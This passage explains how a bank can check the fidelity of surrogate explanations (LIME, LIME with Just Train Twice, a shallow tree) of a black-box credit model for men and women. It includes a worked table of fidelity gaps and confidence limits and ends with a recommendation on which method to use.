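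The officer can't tell from group figures which explanations are wrong, and the figures may lead her to distrust all explanations for women. If the explanations come from a surrogate, software can check each case by comparing the surrogate's decision with the black box's before it shows the explanation. If the two disagree, the officer gets a warning in place of the explanation and reviews the case herself. The bank should count these warnings by group, since otherwise nobody would notice that women go without explanations more often. The check can't catch a surrogate that reaches the same decision as the black box for a different reason, so the bank still needs to test the features that the explanations cite.

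Suppose a bank requires at least 85% fidelity for each sex and a gap of at most 5 points, and wants the whole 95% interval to meet both limits. It tests three methods on 2,000 men and 2,000 women:

| Method | Men | Women | Gap, with 95% interval | Lower limit for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 93% | 84% | 9 (7.0 to 11.0) | 82.4% |
| LIME with Just Train Twice | 92% | 89% | 3 (1.2 to 4.8) | 87.6% |
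| Shallow tree | 86% | 86% | 0 (−2.2 to 2.2) | 84.5% |

Ordinary LIME exceeds the limit on the gap. The tree has no measured gap, but the bank can't be confident that it reaches 85% for either sex. A readable model predicts repayment correctly for 80% of men and women, compared with 81% for the black box. If the bank owns its model and can accept losing that percentage point of accuracy, it should use the readable one. If it buys its scores from a company that keeps the model secret, it should choose LIME with Just Train Twice, confirm the figures on new applicants because it picked the best of several results, and tell its loan officers to expect a warning for about 8 in 100 men and 11 in 100 women.
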